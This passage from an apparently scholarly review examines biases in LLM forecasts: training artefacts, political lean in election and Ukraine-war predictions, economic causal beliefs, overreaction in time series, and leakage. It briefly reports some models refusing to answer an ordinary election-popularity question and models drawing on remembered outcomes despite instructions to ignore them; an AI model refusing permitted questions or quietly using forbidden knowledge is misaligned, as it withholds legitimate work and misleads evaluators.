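Training on outcomes causes a different problem if the trainer uses questions as soon as they resolve. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes at any time, but it can usually resolve No only when the deadline passes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows by simulation that even perfect forecasts look miscalibrated while some deadlines are still ahead. Suppose 200 events each have a 30% chance of happening by their deadline. For 100 of them the deadline has passed, and 30 resolved Yes and 70 No. The other 100 are halfway to their deadline, and 15 have already happened. The trainer has 115 resolved questions, and 45 of them (39%) are Yes. A model trained on them would learn to forecast 39% for events with a 30% chance. The trainer can avoid this the same way as in tests,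 by leaving out every question whose deadline is still in the future.

Some training methods also distort the reward. Levy used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes many answers to the same question. Each answer's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If an event has a true probability of 30% and the model gives two answers, 0.2 and 0.4, both are equally far from the truth and have the same expected Brier score, 0.22, so a fair reward would favour neither.

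If the event doesn't happen, the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.4 get Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16, so the lower forecast scores better by 0.12. If it does happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36, so the higher forecast scores better by 0.28. When the event has a 30% chance, these margins balance on average, since 0.7 × 0.12 equals 0.3 × 0.28. But dividing by the standard deviation turns both margins into the same rewards, +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The lower forecast scores better 70% of the time, so its average reward is +0.4. A forecast of 0.1 gets the same average reward against 0.3, even though 0.3 is exactly right.

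When the training target is the outcome, this formula pushes forecasts towards 0 for events with less than even odds and towards 1 for the rest. Since most forecasting questions resolve No, the push is usually downwards. It disappears if the trainer skips the division. It also disappears if the target is a market price, because the same answer is then closest every time. That may be part of why prices worked better for Levy, in addition to the noise.

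Questions that all depend on one election can also distort training. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can improve its chance of ranking first on such questions by betting confidently on one result instead of averaging over both. They are discussing tests, but a trainer who rewards a model on these questions, or keeps whichever version scores best, risks favouring the same kind of bet. The model could then lean towards predicting one party's success because of how a single election turned out.

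Training corrects errors mainly on the kinds of question it includes. Among the 1,502 most recent questions in Li and colleagues' Polymarket sample, 243 were about sports and 178 about cryptocurrency, but only 34 were about geopolitics. A model trained on a similar mix would get far more feedback on questions about football than on questions about ceasefires.

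## Political and geopolitical questions

Researchers have collected a lot of evidence that LLMs give left-leaning answers to political questions, but much less on whether their forecasts are also politically biased. A model's opinion about what should happen need not affect its estimate of what will happen. For example, a model that supports a higher minimum wage can still correctly give a bill to raise it a 5% chance of passing. If the opinion did affect the forecast, it could push the probability up or down, since supporters of a cause are sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic about its chances.

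### Left-leaning answers

Most of the evidence on models' opinions comes from giving them questionnaires written for people. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) reviews studies that used political orientation tests, voting-advice tools and summaries of news articles. Most of them report a mild to strong left lean in the leading models, especially on polarised topics.

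In a typical test, reported in *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German federal agency's tool for matching voters with parties. They measured each model's agreement with five parties in the German parliament, allocated imaginary seats in proportion to that agreement, and averaged the parties' positions, weighted by seats, on a scale from −100% (left) to +100% (right). Every model scored left of zero, by an average of 9 percentage points for the smallest models, 14 for medium-sized ones and 22 for the largest.

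A model that agrees equally with all five parties scores zero on this scale, but zero isn't the political centre. The real parliament scores 37% to the right. The Greens are placed at zero because of where they sit in the chamber, so a model that agreed only with them would count as unbiased. A model that answered at random would also score about zero. Larger models may therefore look more left-wing partly because their answers are less random.

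The main objection to such tests is that the format changes the result. One model in the German study answered "Neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none of them in English. Hagendorff considers many of the questionnaire studies methodologically poor, and cites work in which the political lean depended on the topic or the phrasing. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which draws on Swiss election and referendum data, makes the same objection in its subtitle, "LLM Political Bias Is Instrument-Dependent". Some models also tend to favour Yes or No. If most statements in a questionnaire are left-wing proposals, a model that agrees with everything will look left-wing.

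Hagendorff still concludes that the lean is real because so many studies report it. The reported direction is probably right, but the size is much less certain, because studies that share a weak method can also share its errors.

Tests that don't use questionnaires also mostly find a left lean. In a May 2026 study, Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. According to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026), the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned right. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) is closer to forecasting because it concerns factual claims. It found that the details models invented when answering questions about news articles leaned left, even when the article leaned right.

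Some answers that look politically biased may be accurate. A week after the 2026 midterm elections, a Princeton team had 167 people ask ChatGPT whom they should have voted for given a priority such as the cost of childcare. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, most of them Democrats. But a Democrat may well be the better match for a voter who cares most about childcare.

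Hagendorff argues more broadly that training a model to be harmless and honest inevitably makes it lean left, in part because honest answers about climate change or vaccines follow a scientific consensus that the far right rejects more often. If so, a left-leaning answer to a factual question needn't be a mistake. Forecasts can be used to test that claim because they can eventually be checked against what happened. If a model's factual beliefs lean left only because the facts do, its signed errors should show no political pattern.

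### Forecasts of the 2024 presidential election

Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) published a forecast of the American presidential election the day before the vote, in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*. They asked an LLM what percentage of the vote each candidate would win in each state, and recorded the probability it assigned to every whole number from 0 to 100. They used these distributions to calculate each candidate's chance of winning each state, and then the election. The forecast had Kamala Harris beating Donald Trump by 303 electoral votes to 235, and winning in 95% of cases. Trump won by 312 to 226.

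Bradshaw and colleagues found that LLMs generally favoured Democrats in swing states but not in safe ones, as we would expect if a lean matters mainly where the evidence is inconclusive. The 95% figure depends heavily on the method's assumption that states are independent. Suppose a candidate must win three of five equally large states and has a 65% chance in each. Her chance of winning overall is 76% if the states are independent, but 65% if they all swing together. States tend to swing together, so assuming independence turned a modest lean in several states into near certainty about the national result.

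The same dependence limits what the result can prove. Trump won all seven main swing states, so a forecaster who gave Harris 50% in each would have a mean signed error of +0.50 in her favour, mostly because of a single national swing.

In a more informative side experiment, Bradshaw and colleagues ran imaginary contests between five Republicans and five Democrats in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The model strongly favoured the Democrats, except against Trump in 2016, a result it had seen in training. Memory also explains why its "forecasts" of the actual 2020 election were within half a percentage point on average. Imaginary contests have no outcomes to check the forecasts against, but it's hard to believe that Democrats would have had such an advantage in three quite different elections. The pattern suggests that the model leans Democratic, at least with that prompt.

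Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, studied the candidates' popularity instead of their chances of winning. They used model answers that other researchers had collected almost daily during the campaign. The prompt asked each model to predict how voters would respond to an exit-poll question about whether they viewed a candidate favourably or unfavourably. Parikh and colleagues compared the predictions with five national polls from July to October 2024.

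All nine model versions compared overstated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 percentage points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both predicted well above 80%. Internet search didn't consistently improve the predictions. Part of the gap may arise because the models were predicting the views of people who would vote, while three of the five polls sampled all adults. That difference could explain a few points but is unlikely to explain 20 or 30.

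The errors for Trump were smaller, and the models put his favourability below two of the polls and above the other three. A simple preference for Democrats should have put him below all five. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had a decade of coverage of Trump to learn from, but little about Harris as a presidential candidate. The wording may also have contributed, because "Favorable" came first in the prompt. A lean towards the first option would raise both candidates' figures and hide part of any lean against Trump. Asking again with the options reversed would have tested this.

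A model that overstates a candidate's popularity will presumably overestimate her chances of winning too, but Parikh and colleagues didn't examine the probabilities of victory that the models gave. The models also date from 2024, and several refused to answer. Claude 3 Haiku declined the question about Harris but answered the one about Trump, so the sample of usable answers may have a political slant.

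Other researchers have had models play individual voters and then added up the votes. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated about 330,000 voters in the 2024 election and predicted the correct winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.). All four misses were states that Trump won and the model predicted for Harris. The paper treats this as a partisan lean, but Trump won 31 of the 51 contests, so four misses scattered at random would all fall in his states about 13% of the time.

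*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found that Claude exaggerated the real political difference between men and women when simulating voters in three elections. The simulated men were 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points less Democratic than real male voters, while the simulated women were 3.3 to 8.6 points more Democratic than real female voters. These errors were in opposite directions and largely cancelled, so the overall result was never off by more than 3.1 points. Running the simulation again doesn't reduce these errors, because the model makes the same mistake about the same voter each time.

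### The midterms of November 2026

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were a chance to test newer models on a result they couldn't have seen. Democrats won both chambers, with a projected 255 to 260 seats in the House, according to *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026). On the eve of the vote, prediction markets put their chances of winning at about 94% in the House and 76% in the Senate.

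As of late November, nobody seems to have published a systematic scoring of LLM forecasts of these elections. The closest thing is *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), an informal test in which a blogger had ten chatbots name the winner of each chamber two weeks before the vote. After he told them to read the polls, the betting markets and his own election model, all ten named the Democrats for both chambers. Without that material, six said the Republicans would keep the Senate.

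Earlier forecasts made the same mistake. The AI company Opper runs polls and debates among models. In its debate *What is the most likely outcome of the 2026 U.S. midterm elections?*, saved in July, six models agreed that the Democrats would take the House and the Republicans would hold the Senate. One model changed its answer after reading the others, so the six opinions weren't independent. Most models in another Opper debate, saved in May, predicted the same result. They cited the historical tendency of the president's party to lose House seats and a Senate map that favoured the Republicans.

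The mistakes about the Senate therefore favoured the Republicans, the opposite of what a Democratic lean would suggest, but they don't demonstrate a Republican lean. Morris reports that the markets' average probability of a Democratic Senate between late May and the election was only 51–52%, so predicting a Republican Senate in the summer was reasonable. The winner a model names is also weak evidence of the probability it assigned. If the Democrats' true chance was 35% and a model put it at 45%, the model would have a ten-point Democratic lean and still name the Republicans.

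Out-of-date knowledge is a simpler explanation for at least some of the answers. In a June poll of 23 models by Opper, Llama 4 Scout expected the Democrats to retain the House and the Republicans to gain the Senate, although the Republicans already held both. In the May debate, Perplexity predicted no change because its search had returned irrelevant results from Korea and it had no evidence of a change. A model without recent information tends to fall back on history or the status quo, while a model given polls and market prices can copy them. In either case, the forecast reveals little about the model's own political lean.

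The markets also underrated some Democrats. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) notes that Polymarket gave the Democrat in Iowa a 43% chance, and he won. In South Carolina, the markets gave the Republican a 70% chance, and she lost, according to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). A model that added five percentage points to every Democrat's price would have improved its Brier score in Iowa from 0.32 to 0.27, so a lean toward Democrats could have looked like skill. In 2024, the same lean would have worsened the score of an even forecast for Harris in the seven swing states from 0.25 to 0.30.

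A convincing test would need probabilities for many elections, in several countries and years. Better data on the 2026 elections may already exist. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) takes its questions from the LLM Election Observatory, which collected models' answers about the midterms in the months before the vote, including which party would win the Senate.

### Inferring political bias from forecasting errors

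Elections are only one source of political questions. A broader approach is to score which side each question favours and check whether a forecaster's errors follow the scores. Let the political charge *c* of a question be +1 if people on the left would typically give Yes a higher probability than people on the right, −1 if they would give it a lower one, and 0 if politics makes no difference. A forecaster's signed error on the question is then

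error = *a* + *b* × *c* + noise,

where *a* is its general lean towards Yes and *b* is its political lean. Suppose a model's errors average +0.15 on questions with a charge of +1, and +0.05 on those with a charge of −1. Its general lean is +0.10 and its political lean is +0.05. Once we know *b*, we can subtract *b* × *c* from new forecasts before their outcomes are known. A fuller version gives each question and each forecaster several numbers instead of one, because politics has more than one dimension.

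People could assign the charges by hand, or an algorithm could estimate the charges and the leans together from a table of many forecasters' past errors, by finding the numbers whose products best reproduce the table. The algorithm avoids arguments about which side a question favours, but it has a serious weakness when most of the forecasters are similar models. If every forecaster gives an event 20% and it happens, they all have an error of −0.80, and the algorithm is likely to treat such shared surprises as a political pattern. Subtracting the average error on each question solves this, but it also removes any lean that all the forecasters share. If ten models each lean five points to the left, the differences between them don't reveal that lean. Comparing models can show which is further left, but finding the neutral point requires outcomes from hundreds of questions that don't all depend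 on the same election.

Political factions may also try to influence which questions are used to test for bias. Suppose campaigners say that a policy destroys jobs, but privately doubt it. If models have learned the claim from them, the campaigners have a reason to oppose any question that would measure employment, and to propose questions about harms they are surer of. If political biases on different issues tend to go together, the tester could estimate a bias about one issue from questions about others. But that would give every faction a reason to fight over the whole list of questions. The tester would also need to check whether models' errors cluster across issues as people's opinions do.

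Official statistics raise a related problem. A question about inflation usually resolves according to a figure the government publishes. Someone who expects a president's policies to raise prices may also expect his officials to understate the rise, and these expectations pull the forecast in opposite directions. The suspicion has some basis, since President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. The two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but they would reduce the question's political charge. Halving the charge quadruples the number of questions needed to estimate the lean with the same precision. Questions are safer if they have several independent sources or concern something a government can't easily misreport.

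The method also can't detect bias in values. Two people who agree on every consequence of a tax cut can still disagree about whether it is worth having. A model could show no political lean by this measure and still write more persuasively for one side.

### Forecasts about the war in Ukraine

A bias may favour one country over another in questions about war. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of war crimes and other violations of international law, then made a second version of each with the aggressor and victim swapped. Seven open models analysed both versions, and another model scored how differently they treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15. All seven were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about invented or uncontested ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

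Swapping the countries is a useful test for bias in legal analysis because the same act should receive the same verdict whichever country commits it. The test doesn't work for forecasting, since Russia capturing a Ukrainian town and Ukraine capturing a Russian one aren't equally likely. Khandoga and colleagues instead kept the question the same and changed the text given to the model.

The dataset has about 93,000 predictions from four models about 111 Polymarket contracts from January 2025 to January 2026. Of the contracts, 65 were about whether one side would control a named place by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy. On about eight dates in the life of each contract, the models predicted its price up to seven days ahead. Three of the models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini) had not seen the outcomes in training. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had seen them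 and served as a control.

In the basic condition, a model received only a description of the market and recent price data. Other conditions added a price chart or English-language news. The full English condition combined the chart and the news with a war map and comments from Polymarket traders. The last condition added Ukrainian-language military sources to the full English condition.

On the territorial questions, the three models' predictions averaged 2.0 percentage points above the actual price seven days later in the basic condition, and 3.4 points above it with the full English context. Khandoga and colleagues call this a pro-capture bias because most of the questions were about Russian advances.

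| Model | Bias without news | Change with full English context | Further change with Ukrainian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |

The increase with English context is statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini but not for Flash. When English context raised a prediction, the increase was wrong 64–72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues find that this error rate exceeds 50% by far too much to be chance, and conclude that English-language coverage makes Russian success look more likely than it is.

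### Did the news make the forecasts wrong?

The comparison with 50% is a mistake. Only three of the 65 territorial contracts resolved Yes, so the prices of almost all the others had to fall to zero. In such a sample, most upward pushes will be wrong, whatever text produced them.

This would be true even if the prices were perfectly fair. Suppose a contract trades at 8%, with a 20% chance of rising to 20% over the next week and an 80% chance of falling to 5%. The average of those outcomes is 8%, so the price is fair even though it will probably fall. Someone who raised forecasts at random would be wrong 80% of the time, which is worse than the models did with English news. The right comparison is the share of all weeks in the sample in which the price fell, but Khandoga and colleagues don't report it. Their predictions are public, so someone else could calculate it.

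Their controls don't solve the problem:

- **The model that had seen the outcomes.** Its upward pushes were wrong 72% of the time, about the same as for the other models. Khandoga and colleagues take this as evidence that the fault lies in the text. But falling prices would also produce similar error rates for every model, because all of them faced the same prices.
- **Reversed questions.** They also asked whether Russia would fail to capture each place, with the prices reversed to match. This is a useful check for a lean towards the word "yes". It can't remove the effect of falling prices, because the price of failure rises whenever the price of capture falls.
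- **Diplomatic questions.** English context didn't make these predictions less accurate. That would be a good control if the diplomatic contracts had also mostly drifted towards zero, but the paper doesn't say how many resolved Yes.

Khandoga and colleagues also found that two of the models beat a forecast of no change once all their upward predictions were discarded. They took this to mean that the downward predictions contain real information, but falling prices can also explain it. The study measures accuracy by average absolute error, which favors forecasts of the median price over the mean. In the example above, forecasts of 5%, 8% and 10% have expected absolute errors of 3.0, 4.8 and 6.0 points. A model that always predicted a fall would therefore appear skilled, and anything that raised forecasts would appear to make them less accurate.

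Part of the bias without news may come from the same source. When prices fell, a forecaster who always predicted no change would be too high on average, and by more over longer periods. The models' bias in the basic condition did grow with time, from −0.3 points at six hours to +2.0 points at seven days.

The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy because the models made predictions for the same contracts on the same dates with and without the English context, so falling prices affect both sets equally. The average prediction was 1.4 points higher with the context, which is good evidence that the context raised the probability the models gave to Russian advances. It isn't clear that the news articles alone caused the increase, because the full English context also included the chart, the map and the traders' comments.

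It is harder to say whether the increase was a mistake. It moved the predictions further from the later prices, but all 65 contracts concern the same war in the same year. If the Ukrainian front had collapsed that autumn, the same increase would have looked correct.

Khandoga and colleagues also examined the language of the models' reasoning. The models discussed what would happen "if Russia succeeds" 60 times but never what would happen "if Ukraine succeeds." The wording of the questions may explain this difference, because asking whether Russia will take a town naturally leads to the first hypothetical. Questions about Ukrainian counterattacks would be a fairer test.

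The market prices also overestimated the chance of Russian captures, by 3.5 percentage points. The significance test for that figure treats 382 price readings from 65 contracts as independent. If readings from the same contract were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be about 1.5 points instead of 0.6, so the overestimate is probably real but much less certain than it appears. If it is real, the models' forecasts were further above the actual outcomes than above the market prices.

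Squared bias made up only 2–9% of the models' mean squared error, so removing these biases entirely would have improved their scores only slightly. A bias of three points still matters to someone who adds up forecasts for dozens of towns, because it doesn't cancel out.

### Adding Ukrainian sources

The English-language collection contained 16,457 articles, of which 89% came from Western media and none from Ukrainian-language analysts. Khandoga and colleagues added Ukrainian casualty reports, a defence news site and posts from 16 Telegram channels. These additions reduced the average bias from 3.4 to 3.2 points. Predictions on the territorial questions also became slightly more accurate on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant when each contract was counted once (p = 0.10 to 0.37). On diplomatic questions, the errors of both Gemini 2.5 models grew by about 6%.

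All 16 Telegram channels presented a Ukrainian perspective, by design. Sources that favour one side will appear to correct a bias whenever that side does better than the market expects, as Ukraine did in this sample. A stronger experiment would add Russian-language sources in a separate condition, then test whether they moved forecasts the other way and which set of sources moved forecasts closer to the outcomes. The study supports only the conclusion that the choice of sources can shift a forecast, and that adding sources from one side slightly offset a tilt in the opposite direction.

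Local sources might be more useful for supplying facts that foreign coverage leaves out. One contract was on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before June. The three models that hadn't seen the outcome gave probabilities of 91–95%, reasoning that he would dress formally for a papal funeral. Khandoga and colleagues note that he had avoided suits since the 2022 invasion as a political statement, which most Ukrainians would have known. Casualty reports and military blogs probably wouldn't have included this.

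## Economic questions

Many economic forecasts depend on a belief about cause and effect. Anyone forecasting unemployment after a rise in the minimum wage needs a view on whether higher minimum wages reduce employment. Economists have disputed this for decades, partly along political lines. Such a belief can be factually wrong, unlike the opinions in political questionnaires, and the error then carries over into the forecast.

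### How a belief about a policy changes a forecast

Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing. Unemployment has a 50% chance of rising if the bill passes and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability of a rise is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42.

A model that wrongly assumes the bill has no effect on unemployment uses 0.3 in both cases and gets 0.30. Its forecast is 12 percentage points too low, even though it is right about the bill's chances of passing and about what happens without the bill.

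The error in the forecast equals the mistake about the policy (20 points) multiplied by the chance that the policy passes. If the bill had only a 10% chance, the same mistake would lower the forecast by just two points. Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. On questions near even odds, a bias of 12 points is two standard errors from zero after about 70 independent questions, but a bias of two points takes 2,500. Questions about policies that have already passed show the full 20 points, so 25 are enough.

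### Predicting what economists found

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) directly tested models' beliefs about cause and effect, using 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a paragraph of context and a direction (positive, negative, no significant effect, or mixed). The model has to predict the direction from the other three.

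Without seeing the results, four LLMs also labelled each finding with the direction a supporter of government intervention would expect and the direction a supporter of free markets would expect. By majority vote, the two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched the intervention view in 507 of these, the market view in 371, and neither in 178.

Lee and colleagues define two measures on the 878 findings that matched one side:

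- **Accuracy gap:** the percentage of correct answers on the 507 intervention-side findings, minus the percentage on the 371 market-side findings.
- **Directional error score:** the number of wrong answers that match the intervention view, minus the number that match the market view, as a percentage of all wrong answers.

For example, suppose a model gives 300 wrong answers, of which 110 match the intervention view, 80 match the market view, and 110 match neither. Its directional error score is +10.

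Averaged over 20 models, accuracy was 70.3% when the evidence favoured the intervention view and 59.8% when it favoured the market view, a gap of 10.5 points. Seventeen of the models were more accurate when the evidence favoured the intervention view. The gap averaged 8.5 points for the 13 proprietary models and 14.2 for the seven open ones. In a rerun with 16 of the models, rewording the prompt in five ways barely changed the gap.

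| Model | Correct, intervention side (%) | Correct, market side (%) | Accuracy gap | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5 | 58.2 | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6 | 55.8 | +12.8 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1 | 75.5 | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
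| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 | −10.2 |

The last three models have small gaps in the other direction. Each gap has a standard error of about three points, so all three are consistent with zero.

The gap also varied by field, from +20.2 points in healthcare to +1.0 in trade, with welfare at +14.7. Only 101 findings concerned healthcare and 38 concerned trade, so much of the difference between those two fields could be due to chance.

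Any extra difficulty in predicting market-side findings explains little of the gap, at least as GPT-5-mini judged difficulty. Lee and colleagues had the model rate the difficulty of each finding, then paired findings from the two sides that had the same topic and rating. The gap on the 352 pairs was still 9.5 points.

### Whether the gap is a bias

A more serious problem is that the accuracy gap could arise without ideology. In the data, 57.7% of the findings favour the intervention view, and when the models picked one of the two sides, they picked intervention 59.5% of the time. A model that guesses in proportion to how often each side is right will do better on the more common side.

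Suppose a model knows the answer for 30% of the findings and guesses on the rest, choosing the intervention side 57.7% of the time. It would get 70.4% of the intervention-side findings right and 59.6% of the market-side ones, almost exactly the averages in the study. The match is partly a coincidence, because the real models also answered "no effect" or "mixed" on roughly an eighth of the findings, judging by the paper's averages. With those answers included, the same guessing produces a gap of about seven points, which is still most of the study's 10.5-point gap.

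Pairing the findings by difficulty doesn't remove this effect. The model in the example would have the same accuracy on each side no matter how many findings the tester kept.

The directional error score is the better measure, because guessing of this kind doesn't affect it. The model in the example makes about 150 wrong guesses in each direction, so its score is zero. GPT-5.2 comes close to this, with a gap of 10.2 points and a score of +0.8. The average score was +2.3 for the proprietary models and +7.3 for the open ones. (On the paired findings, 18 of the 20 models had a positive score, compared with 15 before. But pairing makes the two sides equally common, so a model that still picks the intervention side 57.7% of the time will now make more errors in that direction.)

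Relative to the published evidence, some open models lean towards the intervention view, while the proprietary models as a group hardly lean at all. Claude Opus 4.6 may lean slightly the other way. The accuracy gap was also smaller in newer models, which Lee and colleagues interpret as the bias changing over time. The gap may have shrunk partly because newer models know more of the answers and guess less.

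The published evidence could be biased, as news coverage is. If the intervention view is right half the time, but journals publish 80% of the results that favour it and 60% of the others, 57% of published findings favour intervention. A model that learned this proportion from the literature would have a directional error score of zero but would overestimate how often the intervention view is right by seven percentage points. Journals could equally favour results against intervention. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and no test that takes its answers from journals can solve it. The models may also remember some of the papers, so a correct answer may not reflect a general belief about how economies work.

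Using LLMs to label the two views also adds some uncertainty. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the labels and accepted 94% and 98% of them. But they could see each label when judging whether it was valid, and agreeing with a label is easier than producing the same one independently. The labelling models were also given each paper's title, and titles in economics often suggest the result.

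In two Qwen models compared before and after post-training, most of the tilt seems to have appeared during post-training. The directional error score went from −2.0 to +9.6 in the larger model and from +1.9 to +16.9 in the smaller one. Lee and colleagues think the tilt may originate in pretraining, because the accuracy gap was already about ten points in both models before post-training. The comparison covers only two models from one developer, and post-training may have the opposite effect in other families.

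Nobody has shown that models with a high score also make biased forecasts. A forecast has to estimate the size of an effect as well as its direction, and getting the direction wrong hardly matters if the effect is tiny. The closest evidence is on expected returns, from Li and Yu (2025). *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* gave ten models the questions from a survey of American retail investors. The investors expected the stock market to return 7.13% a year over ten years, and funds chosen on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds to return 5.20%. The models expected 6.80% from the market and 6.60% from ESG funds. They were much more optimistic than the investors about ESG funds, but it will take years to find out which group was right.

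### Forecasting a series of numbers

Some economic forecasts require only a judgment of how long a recent change will last, not a theory of policy. People tend to overestimate this. After a few good months, they expect more, even when the series they are forecasting usually falls back to its average.

To test models for the same error, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, repeated an experiment that other economists had designed for people. A computer generates a series in which each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a random shock:

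*x*ₜ = ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

The fraction ρ measures persistence. At ρ = 0 a shock affects only the current value, and at ρ = 1 its effect is permanent. The best forecast is ρ times the latest value for the next step and ρ⁵ times the latest value for five steps ahead. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, these forecasts are 30 and about 4. A forecaster who behaves as if ρ were 0.8 would forecast 40 and about 16.

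Bini and colleagues gave each model a chart of 40 values, collected its forecasts, then revealed the next value, continuing for five rounds. They ran 100 series for each of six values of ρ and calculated the persistence implied by the model's forecasts.

The one-step-ahead forecasts of the large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) implied roughly the right persistence. Those of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the paper classes as smaller models, implied too much, especially when the true persistence was low. People make the same error, and so did the large models when forecasting five steps ahead. Giving the large models the formula for the series made their one-step forecasts worse, but it doesn't have this effect on people.

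The series were random, so the models can't have remembered the answers. That makes this test more informative than the paper's other questions about beliefs, which come from famous psychology experiments that are surely in the training text. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are mostly of historical interest unless newer models behave the same way.

At least one LLM overreacts when it forecasts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran a text version of the experiment on Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and compared changes in its forecasts with its later errors. In the series with no memory, when the model raised its forecast by 10, the actual value was on average 4.6 below the new forecast. In the series with permanent shocks, it was 2.6 below. The model overreacted at all six levels of persistence, even when forecasting one or two steps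 ahead.

Qwen3-32B is fairly small by current standards, so its errors fit the earlier finding that smaller models overreact more. They don't show that models have got worse since GPT-4. The best systems of 2026 may do better, particularly if they can write code, since a few lines are enough to estimate ρ from the data.

Forecasts of share prices show a similar error. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) ran 1,283 contests in which they gave GPT-4o the past weekly returns of ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by how well they would do the following week. It favoured recent winners, as people do, although recent winners in this data tended to do worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave too much weight to recent returns when forecasting the market as a whole.

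GPT-4o was also too optimistic about stock returns. For 500 randomly chosen stocks and months, it was given the previous ten years of monthly returns, which averaged 1.38%. Its forecasts for the next month averaged 2.0%, while the actual returns averaged 1.12%. The ten-year average is the more reliable benchmark because a single month's return is so noisy. Part of the optimism came from forecasting losses too rarely.

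The model's 80% ranges contained the actual return only 69% of the time. Returns were above the range in 19% of cases and below it in 11%. So although its forecasts were too high on average, the model underestimated how often a stock would make a very large gain. Testing only the average forecast would miss this underestimate, and testing only the upper limits might make the model seem pessimistic.

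Better prompts helped only a little. The most effective one that Chen and colleagues tried had GPT-4o study research on this error and rewrite its own instructions, which reduced the excess weight on recent returns by about 30%. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers about beliefs by 3.3 percentage points.

Further training worked much better. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 30,000 examples from simulated series, each paired with the mathematically best forecast. On new series, the model's overreaction became statistically indistinguishable from zero. The training cost a few hundred dollars. But it required knowing the exact best forecast, which is only possible when researchers generate the data themselves. For real stocks, they had to use actual returns as the target, which reversed the model's habit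 and made it expect recent winners to do worse.

### Changing the date to expose memory

Tests on real economic history are prone to leakage. Chen and colleagues reduced it by removing the names and dates. National statistics are harder to anonymize, because a few figures can identify the year. Many researchers instead tell the model to ignore everything it knows about events after a certain date.

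In the Bank of Russia working paper *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a way to check whether models obey instructions to ignore what happened after a given date. One prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, with US interest rates at 3.0%, growth at 3.6% and inflation at 3.5%. It asks for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later, and forbids using any knowledge from after May 2002 except those figures. The Chinese model Kimi-K2 correctly answered 5.0%, citing how fast the Fed had raised rates in the 1990s. The explanation is not enough to tell whether the model reasoned well or remembered the rate.

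Eliseev and Seleznev ask the question again with the same figures and ban, but change the date to 15 February 2030. A model that uses only the figures and its knowledge from before May 2002 should give the same range of answers to both versions. If the answers differ, the model has drawn information from the date, most likely by recognising 2005.

The test covered forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each gave 100 answers to every version. All three models failed for all three variables. A model fails if its answers differ clearly enough on just one date, but the differences were visible on many dates and were largest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic.

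Recognizing the period can change a model's forecast. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. When given these figures with the true date, the models usually interpreted them as the start of a recession. When the date was changed to 2030, they gave higher forecasts for all three variables, and their responses put more emphasis on the risk of inflation. The economy then shrank and the Fed cut its rate almost to zero, so the forecasts with the true date were much more accurate. A tester who used only the true date would conclude that these models are good at spotting recessions, but they would probably be too optimistic about an unfamiliar recession that began with similar figures.

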